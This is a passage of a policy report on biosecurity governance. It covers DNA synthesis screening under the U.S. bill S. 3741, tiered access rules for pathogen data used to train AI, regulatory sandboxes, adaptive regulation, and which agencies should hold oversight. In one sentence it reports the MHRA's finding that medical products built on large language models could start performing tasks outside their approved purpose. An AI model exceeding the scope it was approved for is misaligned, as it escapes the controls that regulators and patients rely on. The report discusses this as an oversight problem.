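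The technology to screen orders by what a DNA sequence does doesn't exist yet. Current tools mostly compare an order with known sequences, so they can flag a harmless gene because it came from a dangerous microbe, and they may have nothing to compare with a new design. S. 3741 would have NIST research and build prototypes of models that predict what a sequence does, which would bring screening closer to a function-based rule. The bill treats these models as a supplement to the list, which is sensible while nobody knows how accurate they will be.

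### False alarms and small companies

Dangerous orders are presumably very rare, so even accurate software will produce mostly false alarms. As an invented example, suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year and should stop ten of them. Its software flags 95% of those ten and 1% of the harmless orders. Reviewers face about 1,010 alerts, of which fewer than ten are real. At an hour per alert, the reviews would take one employee about half a working year.

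A large company can absorb this, but a small one has fewer orders over which to spread its fixed costs. Suppose every company spends $100,000 a year on trained staff, audits and records, plus $50 on each alert. The company with 100,000 orders pays about $1.50 an order. A company with 2,000 orders and about 20 alerts pays about $50 an order, nearly all of it for fixed costs.

Supporters answer that much of the industry already screens. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) notes that many leading American biotechnology companies follow the standards in S. 3741. The bill's endorsers include the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework*, 2026). In June the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined DNA manufacturers in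 an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

This is good evidence that big companies can afford to screen, but much weaker evidence that small ones can. Companies that already pay for screening also have a commercial interest in making their competitors pay. Free software and shared expert reviewers would help small companies more than a lighter rule would, because they reduce the fixed cost of screening without creating a group of suppliers that don't screen.

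### Foreign suppliers and benchtop machines

There are more than 700 known suppliers of synthetic DNA worldwide, but only a small fraction have screening that an outsider can identify, according to Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*. Some of the others may screen without publicising it, and the industry consortium's members hold most of the world's commercial capacity. Still, a national rule leaves many suppliers uncovered. Zakaria and colleagues think that many of these, especially in poorer countries, don't screen because their governments have never considered screening, not because they object to it.

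S. 3741 would cover foreign companies' sales to American customers. Franz expects this to effectively set a global standard, since Chinese suppliers would have to comply to stay in the world's largest market. That is plausible for big exporters but not for companies that sell only at home. The bill also does not cover American companies' sales abroad, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to include.

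Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, are harder to supervise because there may be no outside company to check each order. The November policy moves the check into new machines only. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace older machines but does not require them to.

Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. They run programmes at Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds this field, so they would probably know. Their targets for 2030 are that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% of suppliers recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure means 90% of those that screen, around 72% of suppliers would be screening reliably, which would be a large improvement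 but would still leave around 28% that do not.

Researchers have also found that AI-designed sequences can sometimes escape detection, although developers improved their screening software after learning of the problem. Monrad and colleagues accept that screening may prove less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority. A two-year revision cycle looks slow for a field changing this quickly, so the regulations should let NIST update its technical tests between revisions.

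### Five levels for pathogen data

Screening happens at the end of the design process. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the November policy puts duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of AI models that design sequences. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes acting earlier, by controlling the data that such models learn from. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls of some kind at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar.

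There is some evidence that withholding data limits what a model can do. When developers left many viruses out of the training data for two biological models, the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from them. The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated.

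| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern (the vast majority of biological data) | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual use |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause pandemics among animals | Verified identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
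| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of each use | A secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance | The secure environment with the closest monitoring |

Each level keeps the safeguards of the one below. In the secure environment, known as a trusted research environment, scientists send their code to the data instead of downloading a copy. Staff check the results before anything leaves, and a scientist who trains a model on the most hazardous data can't take the model's raw weights out. Health researchers already use such environments, including OpenSAFELY in England, for patient records, but the environments are unproven for large AI training runs.

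The restrictions would apply only to newly created data. This is a big but practical concession, because nobody can recall files that laboratories worldwide have already copied. The remaining protection depends on how fast the data grow. If the relevant data doubled every two years, data created under the rules would make up half the total after two years and almost nine tenths after six. But if the old data are already enough to train a dangerous model, the rules will achieve little however fast the total grows.

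Scientists would classify a project's data before collecting them, ideally with a simple tool, and a local or regional committee would check the result by a guaranteed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the definitions and review the most worrying projects itself. Scientists could appeal to a separate body. Unlike the July policy's funding conditions, the rules would cover privately funded research. If Congress were slow to act, the NIH could start with its own grant holders, as it did with the recombinant DNA guidelines.

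Bloomfield and colleagues want clear, objective rules, and they criticise earlier policies for relying on what scientists could "reasonably" anticipate from an experiment. Yet their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. They recognise that these definitions are preliminary and leave the board to specify virus families, types of data and quantities, which is most of the difficult work.

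### Open science and closed data

Open data let other scientists check results and reuse the data without repeating the work. Any restriction reduces these benefits, and a slow committee can reduce them a lot. At the NIH, for example, committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions look arbitrary and are hard to appeal.

The proposal answers this in three ways: nearly all data would stay at BDL-0, the deadlines would be guaranteed, and officials would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. The third would matter a great deal, since vaccine developers need a new virus's sequence within days. Controlling the data could also make it safer to publish AI models openly, because outsiders would find it harder to retrain them for harmful purposes.

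BDL-1 is the hardest level to defend. It includes ordinary genome sequences from a huge range of viruses, many of them harmless to people, so plant scientists and ecologists would need permission for data they now download freely. BDL-3 and BDL-4 would affect fewer researchers and cover more worrying data. But the case for concentrating on them depends on models needing measurements of what a virus does, and some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If that approach keeps improving, the lower levels will matter more than the scheme allows for.

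Small laboratories would again face a fixed cost, since a secure environment with enough computing power for AI is expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared one, with user fees covering part of the running costs. NIST might also need access, because a model that predicts whether a DNA order is dangerous would probably have to be trained on the same restricted measurements.

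Gaps in international rules are a bigger problem for pathogen data than for DNA orders, because DNA has to be shipped across a border, whereas a foreign laboratory can quickly publish a dataset to the whole world. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. Until then, a country acting alone should probably restrict only the data that few laboratories elsewhere could produce.

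## Testing an instrument before relying on it, and revising it afterwards

The five levels for pathogen data are still only a proposal. A government could write them into law and see how they work, or it could first test them with a few volunteers. The Federation of American Scientists lists testing before full deployment among its seven requirements for reform. It says tests can range from informal pilots to full sandboxes, but should protect participants and measure success by "substantive outcomes".

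### Forms of trial

The simplest trial is an informal pilot, in which an agency asks a few laboratories to use a draft form for three months and then finds out what went wrong. *Towards an Experimental Governance Framework for Emerging Technologies* (de Andrade, Anttila and colleagues, 2023), written for Meta's policy programme Open Loop and the think tank Demos Helsinki, describes several more elaborate kinds.

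| Form | What happens | Do the ordinary rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Informal pilot | A few volunteers use a draft procedure and comment on it | Yes |
| Policy prototype | Companies follow a draft rule as if it were law, and report what was unclear or expensive | Yes |
| Testbed | Developers try a technology in a shared real or simulated setting | Usually |
| Regulatory sandbox | Selected firms serve a limited number of customers under supervision | The regulator can relax some of them |
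| Experimental law with a sunset clause | A new rule binds people until a set date | The trial rule is the law |

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox, for financial technology firms. Its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* lists four legal tools: licensing a firm for the test only, waiving a rule, advising the firm individually on how the rules apply, and promising in writing not to take enforcement action. In return, the FCA sets safeguards for each test. Some firms had to hold extra capital, and others had to have a qualified adviser check their software's advice.

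Most sandboxes test products without testing the rules that apply to them. De Andrade and colleagues criticise sandboxes for concentrating on compliance with existing law, although they see signs of change. A governance sandbox tests the rule or tool itself, but participants still need protection. If a DNA supplier misses a test order while trying out new screening software, it should not be fined, because otherwise only the most confident suppliers will volunteer.

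### What to settle before a trial starts

Before a trial starts, its organisers should decide what they will measure, what they will compare it with, how long the trial will last, and which result would make them abandon the instrument. If they decide after seeing the data, they can pick whichever measure makes the instrument look best.

The shared mechanism in S. 3741 for spotting dangerous orders split among several DNA suppliers would be a good candidate for a trial. In a hypothetical design, twenty suppliers volunteer, and the organisers draw lots to decide which ten connect to the mechanism immediately and which ten wait a year. Testers then place 100 split orders with each group, using harmless sequences that the screening software treats as dangerous.

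The main outcome is the share of split orders that each group catches, with the group still waiting as the comparison. If the connected suppliers catch 60 and the others catch 10, the mechanism clearly helps, but a result of 14 against 10 could easily be luck. The organisers might agree beforehand to scrap or redesign the mechanism if it catches fewer than half of the split orders or delays honest customers by more than two days on average.

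How long a trial should run depends on how people's behaviour changes. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, found in its sandbox that people may check an AI system's output less carefully once they get used to it being right. A short trial could therefore make human oversight look more reliable than it will be after a year. In the DNA trial, testers could spread their orders over the whole year to see whether reviewers become less careful.

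### The sandbox in S. 3741

Section 5 of the U.S. Senate bill S. 3741 would create a "biotechnology governance sandbox". The Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, who heads NIST, would have a year from enactment to set it up, working with other agencies, companies, academics and civil society groups.

In the sandbox, NIST would provide secure testing of new tools for biosecurity, biosafety and responsible innovation, and could pay private companies for access to suitable facilities. It would bring in experts from outside government to help develop and test "appropriate levels and methods of governance", a phrase broad enough to cover a review board or a tiered access rule as well as software. NIST would also research biological measurement to support technical standards.

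Each year, the Under Secretary would report to the Secretary of Commerce on whether any promising governance strategies had emerged. Section 6 then requires the director of the White House science office to consider which of them, if any, to include in the government's plan for reforming biosecurity oversight. The director could reject them all without giving a reason. Publishing the annual report and requiring the director to respond in writing would be an easy improvement.

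The plan is due 90 days after enactment, and the director must start carrying it out within another 90 days, but the sandbox doesn't have to exist until a year after enactment. The binding screening rules are due by that same date, so the sandbox could not test their first version. It could help with later versions, since the bill requires a review every two years.

The section also lacks some of what the Federation of American Scientists asks for. It gives NIST no power to waive another agency's rules, offers participants no protection from penalties, and doesn't specify any outcome for judging a strategy. NIST could choose the outcomes itself, but as a measurement agency it can't exempt a laboratory from, say, the select agent rules. Without further agreements between agencies, this sandbox would work more like a testbed.

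### The British financial sandbox

By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries. Most were modelled on the British one, which is also the best studied. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) examined the first five groups of firms to enter it, between November 2016 and April 2019. The FCA accepted 118 of 375 applicants.

The groups entered about six months apart, so the researchers could compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later. Over the two years after entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000. Their chance of raising any capital rose by half (a 20% chance, for example, would become 30%). The gain in capital was almost the same when the researchers compared sandbox firms with similar firms that never entered. Firms from the sandbox were also more likely to still be operating, at 75% against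 60%.

The gains were larger for small, young firms and for money from foreign or first-time investors. This suggests that supervision reassured investors who knew little about the firm. But the FCA chooses which firms to admit, and firms choose when to apply, so some of them might have raised more money anyway.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, are less convinced that taking part helped. They paired each sandbox firm with another founded in the same industry and year. The sandbox firms did better than the firms they were paired with, but no better than they had done before entering. The most likely explanation is that the FCA picked stronger firms. The samples were small, with 46 pairs for company accounts and 38 for fundraising, so the study could have missed a modest gain.

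Hellmann and colleagues did find a benefit for other firms. After one start-up entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry and raised more money. These start-ups may have learned from the first firm what the regulator would accept.

Both studies measure money, growth and survival, but not whether customers lost savings, bought unsuitable products or avoided harm because the regulator spotted a problem early. Cornelli and colleagues say that it was too soon to evaluate the effects on consumers. The FCA's own innovation metric doesn't fill this gap, because it counts applications, which show that firms want the service but not whether consumers are safer. Applications rose by about 89% in 2025/26, to 332 across three services, according to the FCA's *Theme 4*.

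The selection also limits what a trial of a rule could show. According to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*, the regulatory sandbox accepted 13% of applicants in 2025, which works out at about 12 firms. An agency that tested a screening duty on a similarly select group would learn how well-run suppliers cope with it, but not how the suppliers that most worry biosecurity experts would, because those suppliers would never apply.

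### Sandboxes for legal services and medical AI

Utah tracked harm in its sandbox for legal services. The state's supreme court opened it in 2020 to let companies try arrangements that the normal rules forbid, such as law firms owned by people who aren't lawyers. According to IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation*, clients had received more than 76,000 services by January 2024 and made 14 complaints. Nine of the complaints involved a defined harm to the consumer, or roughly one for every 8,400 services. Three audits of service quality found no substantial harm.

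Complaints probably understate the harm from bad legal advice, because clients may not realise they have received it. Comparing new providers with ordinary lawyers helps, because lawyers' clients have the same difficulty. LawNext's *Comprehensive Study of Regulatory Reform Finds It Is Driving Substantial Innovation* (2022) reports that the newly authorised providers in Utah and Arizona did not attract substantially more complaints than lawyers did.

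Other features of the trial weaken the result. The court approved none of the applicants in the most innovative category, so the trial provides little evidence about the riskiest ideas. IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver, is evaluating a sandbox built largely on its own model. It estimates that each dollar invested produced $1.17 to $1.71 of social value, but admits gaps in how it compares outcomes and measures the benefit to consumers.

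The measurements got worse as the trial went on. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) notes that the contents of the monthly activity reports changed and that participants found the data requirements unclear. In 2021 the court extended the trial from two years to seven. The extension gives slow effects time to appear, but it also lets the trial become the normal arrangement before the court has decided on it. The trial ends in 2027, when the court will decide what to keep.

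The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers a sandbox for medical AI that ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The MHRA received 51 applications and chose seven products, including software that summarises hospital discharge notes and a tool for detecting genetic eye disease. All seven went through workshops built around simulated problems, and some were also tested on data. Even the "real-world" tests used old or artificial data and stayed separate from patients' care.

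The regulator learned that, without active safeguards, products based on large language models could start performing tasks outside their approved purpose. It also learned that manufacturers needed to distinguish statistically significant changes in performance from changes that matter to patients.

An outside research agency, Woodnewton, evaluated the programme through interviews, observation and surveys. Participants were very satisfied, but they wanted the lessons turned into clearer guidance, and technical experts thought tests should last six to twelve months. The evaluation covers satisfaction and learning. It can't show whether the sandbox made patients safer, and a programme with seven products and no live patients could hardly have provided that evidence. The MHRA now has funding for three more years, which should be long enough to see whether the programme leads to any changes in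 guidance.

### Adaptive regulation

Even a good trial only tests an instrument against the technology of the day. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), published by George Washington University, argues that adaptive regulation should be the default for emerging technologies. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, has long promoted the idea. The argument starts from four features that such technologies often have:

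- regulators know little about them at first;
- they keep changing;
- they may bring extreme dangers or benefits;
- people react to the rules, for instance by evading them or by campaigning against them.

The first two are the main reasons to make adaptive regulation the default, because scheduled revision lets regulators use what they learn and keep up with changes. The other two need extra measures. The paper recommends describing extreme dangers in advance and planning for different scenarios. Where people are likely to get around a rule, it recommends that regulators prepare to cope with the harm as well as prevent it. With DNA screening, that would mean stockpiling vaccines in case a dangerous order gets through.

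Every rule changes eventually, so planning for change distinguishes adaptive regulation from other regulation. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), the report of a conference that Wiener helped to organise, gives a two-part definition. The people who write the rule must commit early to reviewing it periodically, and they must set up a way to collect the evidence those reviews will need.

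American air-quality standards meet both conditions. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to reconsider its limits for the main pollutants periodically. Its staff review the published research, and an independent committee of scientists checks their work. A survey cited in the IRGC report found only five American programmes that routinely worked this way, including ones for aircraft and drug safety.

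The alternative to testing an instrument first is to wait for a disaster. The Federation of American Scientists calls this the "whoops then fix" cycle, in which something goes wrong and the government adopts whatever solution is available and gives the job to whichever agency is convenient. If nothing goes wrong, a rule can stay in force long after the reason for it has gone. For example, regulators once required extra metal in cast parts because nobody fully understood casting, and the requirement remains even though engineers now understand it well.

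A crisis can also lead to planned revision. The Netherlands strengthened its flood defences after the 1953 disaster, and from the 1990s it gradually moved to testing and updating them on a schedule. Disasters will always prompt some changes, but a government that already has a review process can respond with better evidence.

A law can require officials to review a rule without requiring them to change it. Network Law Review's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* criticizes the EU's AI Act because the European Commission "may" propose revisions in response to new developments but doesn't have to. An article in JOLT Digest, published by a Harvard law journal, suggests laws that take effect automatically when AI reaches a specified point. Such laws remove officials' discretion, but only for developments that legislators have foreseen. A simpler remedy is to require officials to publish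 their reasons whenever a review finds a problem and they leave the rule unchanged.

### Version control for rules

The Federation of American Scientists wants the government to "treat oversight like software, with version control". Programmers number and date each release of a program, and log what changed and why. They can return to an earlier version if an update causes trouble, and they announce when they will stop supporting an old one.

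An invented standard for DNA screening shows how this could work for a rule.

| Version | Change | Reason in the log | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, January 2028 | First binding standard | Results of a one-year trial | Agency, after public consultation |
| 1.0.1, March 2028 | Corrects a wrong cross-reference | A supplier reported the mistake | Staff |
| 1.1, September 2028 | Adds 12 sequences for one year | New research on a virus | Expert panel |
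| 2.0, January 2030 | Lowers the shortest length checked from 50 to 30 nucleotides | Testers got shorter pieces past the software | Agency, after public consultation |
| 1.1 retired, July 2030 | Suppliers must use 2.0 | Six months to change over | Set when 2.0 comes out |

The numbers separate small corrections from large changes, so officials can fix a wrong cross-reference without waiting for the next full review. The log shows suppliers which rule applied on the day they shipped an order, and it shows later reviewers the original reason for each requirement. If that reason no longer holds, as with the extra metal in castings, reviewers have grounds to remove the requirement. Officials would have to keep some details out of the public log, such as exactly how testers beat the software.

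Medical AI regulators are working on a similar approach for products, in which a manufacturer can agree in advance on the changes it will make to a device and how it will check them. The MHRA's report recommends guidance on these plans that covers version control and how to return to an earlier version. It also suggests that manufacturers decide beforehand what to measure and which levels would allow, pause or end a planned change. Officials could attach similar conditions to a new rule.

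The comparison with software has limits. A programmer can undo a bad update in minutes, but nobody can recall a dangerous piece of DNA that a customer has already copied. People also need time to learn a new rule, and in many countries the law requires public consultation before an agency changes one.

A sunset clause forces officials to decide whether to renew a rule, but it also lets a safety rule lapse because a legislature is deadlocked. As with a pause, what happens when nobody acts should depend on the hazard. An old DNA screening standard, for example, should stay in force until a new one replaces it.

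### The costs of regular revision

Investors and researchers want to know what the rules will be in five years. The IRGC report finds that companies dislike variable rules and fear that revisions will only make them stricter. A company may decide against building a factory, or a student may avoid a field, if the next review could make the work illegal. Supporters of scheduled reviews usually reply that the rules will have to change anyway as the technology does, and that a scheduled review is easier to plan for than a sudden overhaul after an accident. Suppliers also had little certainty during the long wait for a new DNA screening framework. Officials can reduce the uncertainty further by letting projects finish under the rules they started under, unless new evidence shows a serious danger.

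Every review also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rules, and large companies can afford to attend all of them. Reviews can reopen political bargains that were hard to strike. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) gives this difficulty as a reason why institutions prefer to leave rules alone. A partial answer, drawn from air-quality regulation, is to have independent scientists assess the evidence before officials decide what to do about it. Limiting each review to questions on which there is new evidence also helps, as does not holding reviews too often. These measures will not stop lobbying, but unplanned revisions attract lobbyists too, and usually take place with less evidence available.

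Flexibility can become an excuse for weakening a rule. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, support adaptive rules for AI but warn of weak oversight and of companies capturing the process. They recommend binding minimum standards that regulators can improve as knowledge grows. A published log of changes would make it easier to notice when a rule is quietly weakened. Officials could also require evidence as strong for loosening a rule as for tightening it, and hire a "red team" to look for ways around a proposed rule before it takes effect.

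People can easily overlook flexibility that a regulation already has. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the compute threshold for the most capable models, but Reuel and Undheim criticise the Act for having no provision to update it.

The most serious limitation of a trial is that it is unlikely to reveal a rare disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty laboratories try a new safety rule for two years, and that under this rule each laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a serious escape. The trial has a 96% chance of ending without one. If the government then applied the rule to 1,000 laboratories for ten years, it should expect about ten escapes. To be 95% confident that the annual risk was below 1 in 1,000, the original twenty laboratories would have to go about 150 years without an escape.

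Organisers can partly avoid this problem by measuring more common events. Laboratories can report spills and failed seals, which happen far more often than escapes. Screening software is even easier to test, because testers can create as many attempts as they like. If a tool catches all of 300 realistic test orders, the organisers can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of orders of that kind. That figure doesn't cover tricks the testers didn't think of, so they would need to keep inventing new ones after the tool was in general use.

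## Who should do the work: coordinating agencies or a body that builds instruments

Somebody has to recruit suppliers for a trial of new screening software, pay the testers, judge the results and replace the rule when it stops working. No American biosecurity agency is responsible for all of these tasks. Congress could give an official a coordination mandate to align the work of existing agencies, or give an institution a development mandate to build new tools itself.

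### The Governance Coordination Committee

Gary Marchant, the law professor who described the pacing problem, and Wendell Wallach, a scholar at Yale's bioethics centre, argued for coordination in a 2015 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Their essay, "Coordinating Technology Governance", uses nanotechnology as its main example. In the 2000s several federal agencies, a national research initiative, university centres, standards bodies and campaign groups all worked on the safety of nanomaterials, and produced more than a dozen significant voluntary schemes. Much of this work was useful, but nobody coordinated it.

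Marchant and Wallach proposed a Governance Coordination Committee for each emerging technology to coordinate its governance. The committee would track every programme and proposal, point out gaps and contradictions, and bring companies, officials and critics together to recommend solutions. Journalists and the public could also get reliable information from it. A committee on drones, for instance, might notice that the aviation regulator doesn't deal with privacy, then work with industry, legislators and campaigners on how to oversee privacy and fund that oversight.

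The committee would have to try soft measures first, such as industry codes and certification schemes, and propose legislation only if those were impossible or inadequate. Marchant and Wallach thought this order would give the committee some bargaining power, because it could warn companies that if they did not police themselves, it would recommend a law they would like even less. The warning would work only if legislators took the committee's advice seriously.

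Nobody can enforce a soft measure directly. Wallach and Marchant (2018), in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, suggested indirect methods. A committee could promote a code of practice for AI, which companies would publicly promise to follow. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and it treats a broken public promise as one, so a company that signed the code and ignored it would risk a federal case. Insurers could make compliance a condition of cover, and courts could treat the code as evidence of what a careful company does. These methods need no new legislation. But a company that never signs has no promise to break, and the least careful companies are the most likely to stay out.

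In 2016 Wallach began a pilot project for AI and robotics that was meant to create a global committee first and then national or regional ones. Two years later the global committee did not yet exist, and Wallach and Marchant were proposing an international congress to prepare for it. No government appears to have set up a committee of the kind they described.

Money may be part of the reason. Issues in Science and Technology called funding probably the most difficult open question. The closest precedent, the International Council on Nanotechnology, charged its industry members $50,000 a year, which made some campaign groups reluctant to take part. Marchant and Wallach preferred public or foundation money, or joint funding like that of the Health Effects Institute, which is supported by the Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry.

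Even a well-funded committee would only have organised other people's work, without producing data of its own. If no agency or company had a suitable tool, the committee could only have recommended that somebody develop one.

### The seven requirements

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) starts from that limitation. Its brief sets out seven requirements for a new biosecurity system, in four stages. The last column gives examples.

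| Stage | Requirement | Example for DNA screening |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the concern | 1. Identify concerns before choosing tools, and independently of that choice | Ask how someone could misuse made-to-order DNA, even if no agency could act on the answer |
| Assess the concern | 2. Judge by risk, with many sectors taking part and none dominating | Consult manufacturers, university scientists and security officials |
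| Assess the concern | 3. Cover every stage of innovation and every source of money | Include private customers and benchtop machines |
| Innovate the solution | 4. Create new instruments when the old ones are inadequate | Develop screening software and a duty to use it |
| Test before deployment | 5. Test instruments before full deployment | Try to get suspicious orders past volunteer suppliers |
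| Deploy and iterate | 6. See solutions through to implementation | Give one official responsibility for missed deadlines |
| Deploy and iterate | 7. Treat oversight like software, with version control | Add new sequences between full reviews |

FAS says the government needs these seven capabilities but leaves open which institution should have them. It insists on all seven because omitting any one would leave a particular kind of failure uncorrected. That is a reasonable ideal, but a body with five of them could still be a big improvement.

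According to FAS, when a new danger reaches the White House, senior officials have no single agency to which they can give the problem. The argument against relying on coordination alone is that a coordinator can assign tasks only to agencies that can do them. Even if a president had appointed a biosecurity coordinator in 2006, no agency could have required every DNA supplier in the country to screen orders.

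Grant conditions are an old tool, but in the same example the 2024 conditions applied to most American customers for synthetic DNA. An energetic coordinator might have arranged them years earlier, since the screening software already existed. The FAS argument is therefore strongest for the remaining customers and for tools that nobody has built, such as a system for detecting a dangerous order split among several suppliers.

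### Three plans for American biosecurity

FAS builds on the work of a congressional commission that wanted both kinds of mandate, in separate institutions. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) recommends a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House. Its director, appointed by the president, would have a small staff, write a national strategy and lead a committee of agencies. The director would also hold a post in the White House budget office and oversee the government's biotechnology spending. That would give the director more influence than Marchant and Wallach's committee, because agencies listen to people who can affect their budgets. But the office's main purpose would be to help the United States compete in biotechnology, with safety a small part of its work.

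Protection against harm comes in a later chapter, where the Commission suggests a new entity with five duties:

- identify new risks and weaknesses in existing oversight;
- pay for research and tools, in the style of the government agencies that fund risky, ambitious projects;
- develop good practice and encourage people to adopt it;
- bring biosafety and biosecurity policies together and oversee them;
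- work with other countries.

The fourth duty would give the entity a lot of power. The entity would immediately modernise and oversee the select agent programme and enforce DNA screening. It would also license laboratories at the two highest biosafety levels and accredit some of their staff. It could test new tools in a sandbox too, so it would have an almost complete development mandate.

The Commission is less definite about this entity than about the coordination office, which it says Congress "must" establish. On safety, its formal recommendation is only that Congress must direct the executive branch to advance safe, secure and responsible research. In the text that follows, it says the country "could" create a consolidated capability and offers the new entity as "one solution". FAS is right that the Commission rejected the existing arrangement, but it left room for other designs.

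In September 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) also asked Congress for a national agency, which it called an "innovation hub" for biosecurity and biosafety. The agency would be independent, cover human, animal and plant health, and work with companies on new technical solutions. NTI did not specify what the agency could compel anyone to do. It wanted 1 to 2% of federal investment in biotechnology to go to innovation in biosecurity and biosafety. Applied to the $15 billion the Commission wants over five years, that would be $30 million to $60 million a year.

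Section 6 of the U.S. Senate bill S. 3741 would do much less. The director of the White House science office would have 90 days to list every federal biosecurity and biosafety power, find gaps and overlaps, consult companies and academics, and write a plan. Within another 90 days, the director would have to start carrying out the plan, using only administrative action that existing law allows, and report to Congress on whether some powers belong in a common body and whether that requires creating a new body.

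That last condition limits what the plan could achieve. The White House could, for example, get agencies to agree on a single inspection form, but it could not extend the rules to privately funded laboratories. It also could not move the select agent programme, because Congress assigned that programme to the health and agriculture departments by law. Evans and colleagues, who work at FAS, hope the assessment will lead to a central hub for oversight, and admit that 90 days is ambitious. They want to prepare options before the bill passes so that the result isn't "another study that gathers dust".

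| Proposal | Body | What it would develop | Whom it could compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's coordination office | Small White House office | A national strategy | Nobody outside government |
| Commission's safety entity | New body, preferably in the Commerce Department | Tools, standards, training and a sandbox | High-containment laboratories, holders of select agents, DNA suppliers |
| NTI's agency | New independent agency | Policies and technical solutions | Not specified |
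| Section 6 of S. 3741 | None at first | A plan for reform | Nobody new |

### Thirteen years, ten years and 18 months

The Commission and FAS both cite the thirteen years between versions of the guidance on DNA screening and the ten years between versions of the policy on oversight of dual-use research. In a fast-moving field, gaps this long are good evidence that the system is slow, but they don't show how long officials spent working on the policies or what caused the delay. The Commission found that many of the agencies responsible see biosecurity as peripheral to their main work and have little incentive to deal with it. If that is the cause, a coordinator with influence over budgets might help as much as a new agency would.

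FAS also claims that a single responsible body would have rolled out screening in 18 months and prototyped a no-fault system for reporting suspicious orders within two years. This can't be tested, but it can be roughly compared with two actual timelines. The first requirements of the 2024 framework were due about 18 months after President Biden ordered agencies to act. The replacement came out exactly 18 months after President Trump's order of 5 May 2025, which is recorded in a notice on the health department's ASPR page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

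Existing agencies have twice produced a screening policy at roughly the speed that FAS expects from a new body, after a president told them to. This comparison makes them look somewhat better than they should, because officials had earlier guidance to build on, both policies covered only federally funded buyers, and the second missed its deadline by more than a year. Still, the long wait before 2023 may have been due more to the lack of a presidential order than to the lack of a dedicated agency.

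The second policy also replaced the first before the first had much chance to work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that a future administration could revise the November policy in turn. A statute would make the rules more durable whether or not Congress created a new agency.

Specialised agencies can be slow too, even when they have a clear subject, a legal mandate and a deadline. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, and told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which it had established in 2018, to write the detailed rules. Four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank.

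### The costs of reorganising

The best-known American agency merger is a discouraging precedent. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress combined 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. GAO, Congress's audit office, put the merger on its list of high-risk programmes in 2003, and ten years later the department's management was still on the list. The federal disaster agency lost some of its functions and independence in the merger. After its poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress restored some of what the agency had lost.

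A biosecurity merger would involve far fewer people, so it should cause less disruption. But select agent inspections must continue while staff change departments. The Commission would have its entity take on the select agent programme at once. It would be safer to create the part that develops tools first, and to move existing programmes only after that part had produced something useful.

### Promoting and policing the same field

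The Commission considers the Commerce Department the logical home for the new entity, partly because the department has a culture of promoting innovation. That culture is also a reason for concern, because an official whose department wants American biotechnology to beat China's may find it hard to close a leading company's laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that the two roles conflicted.

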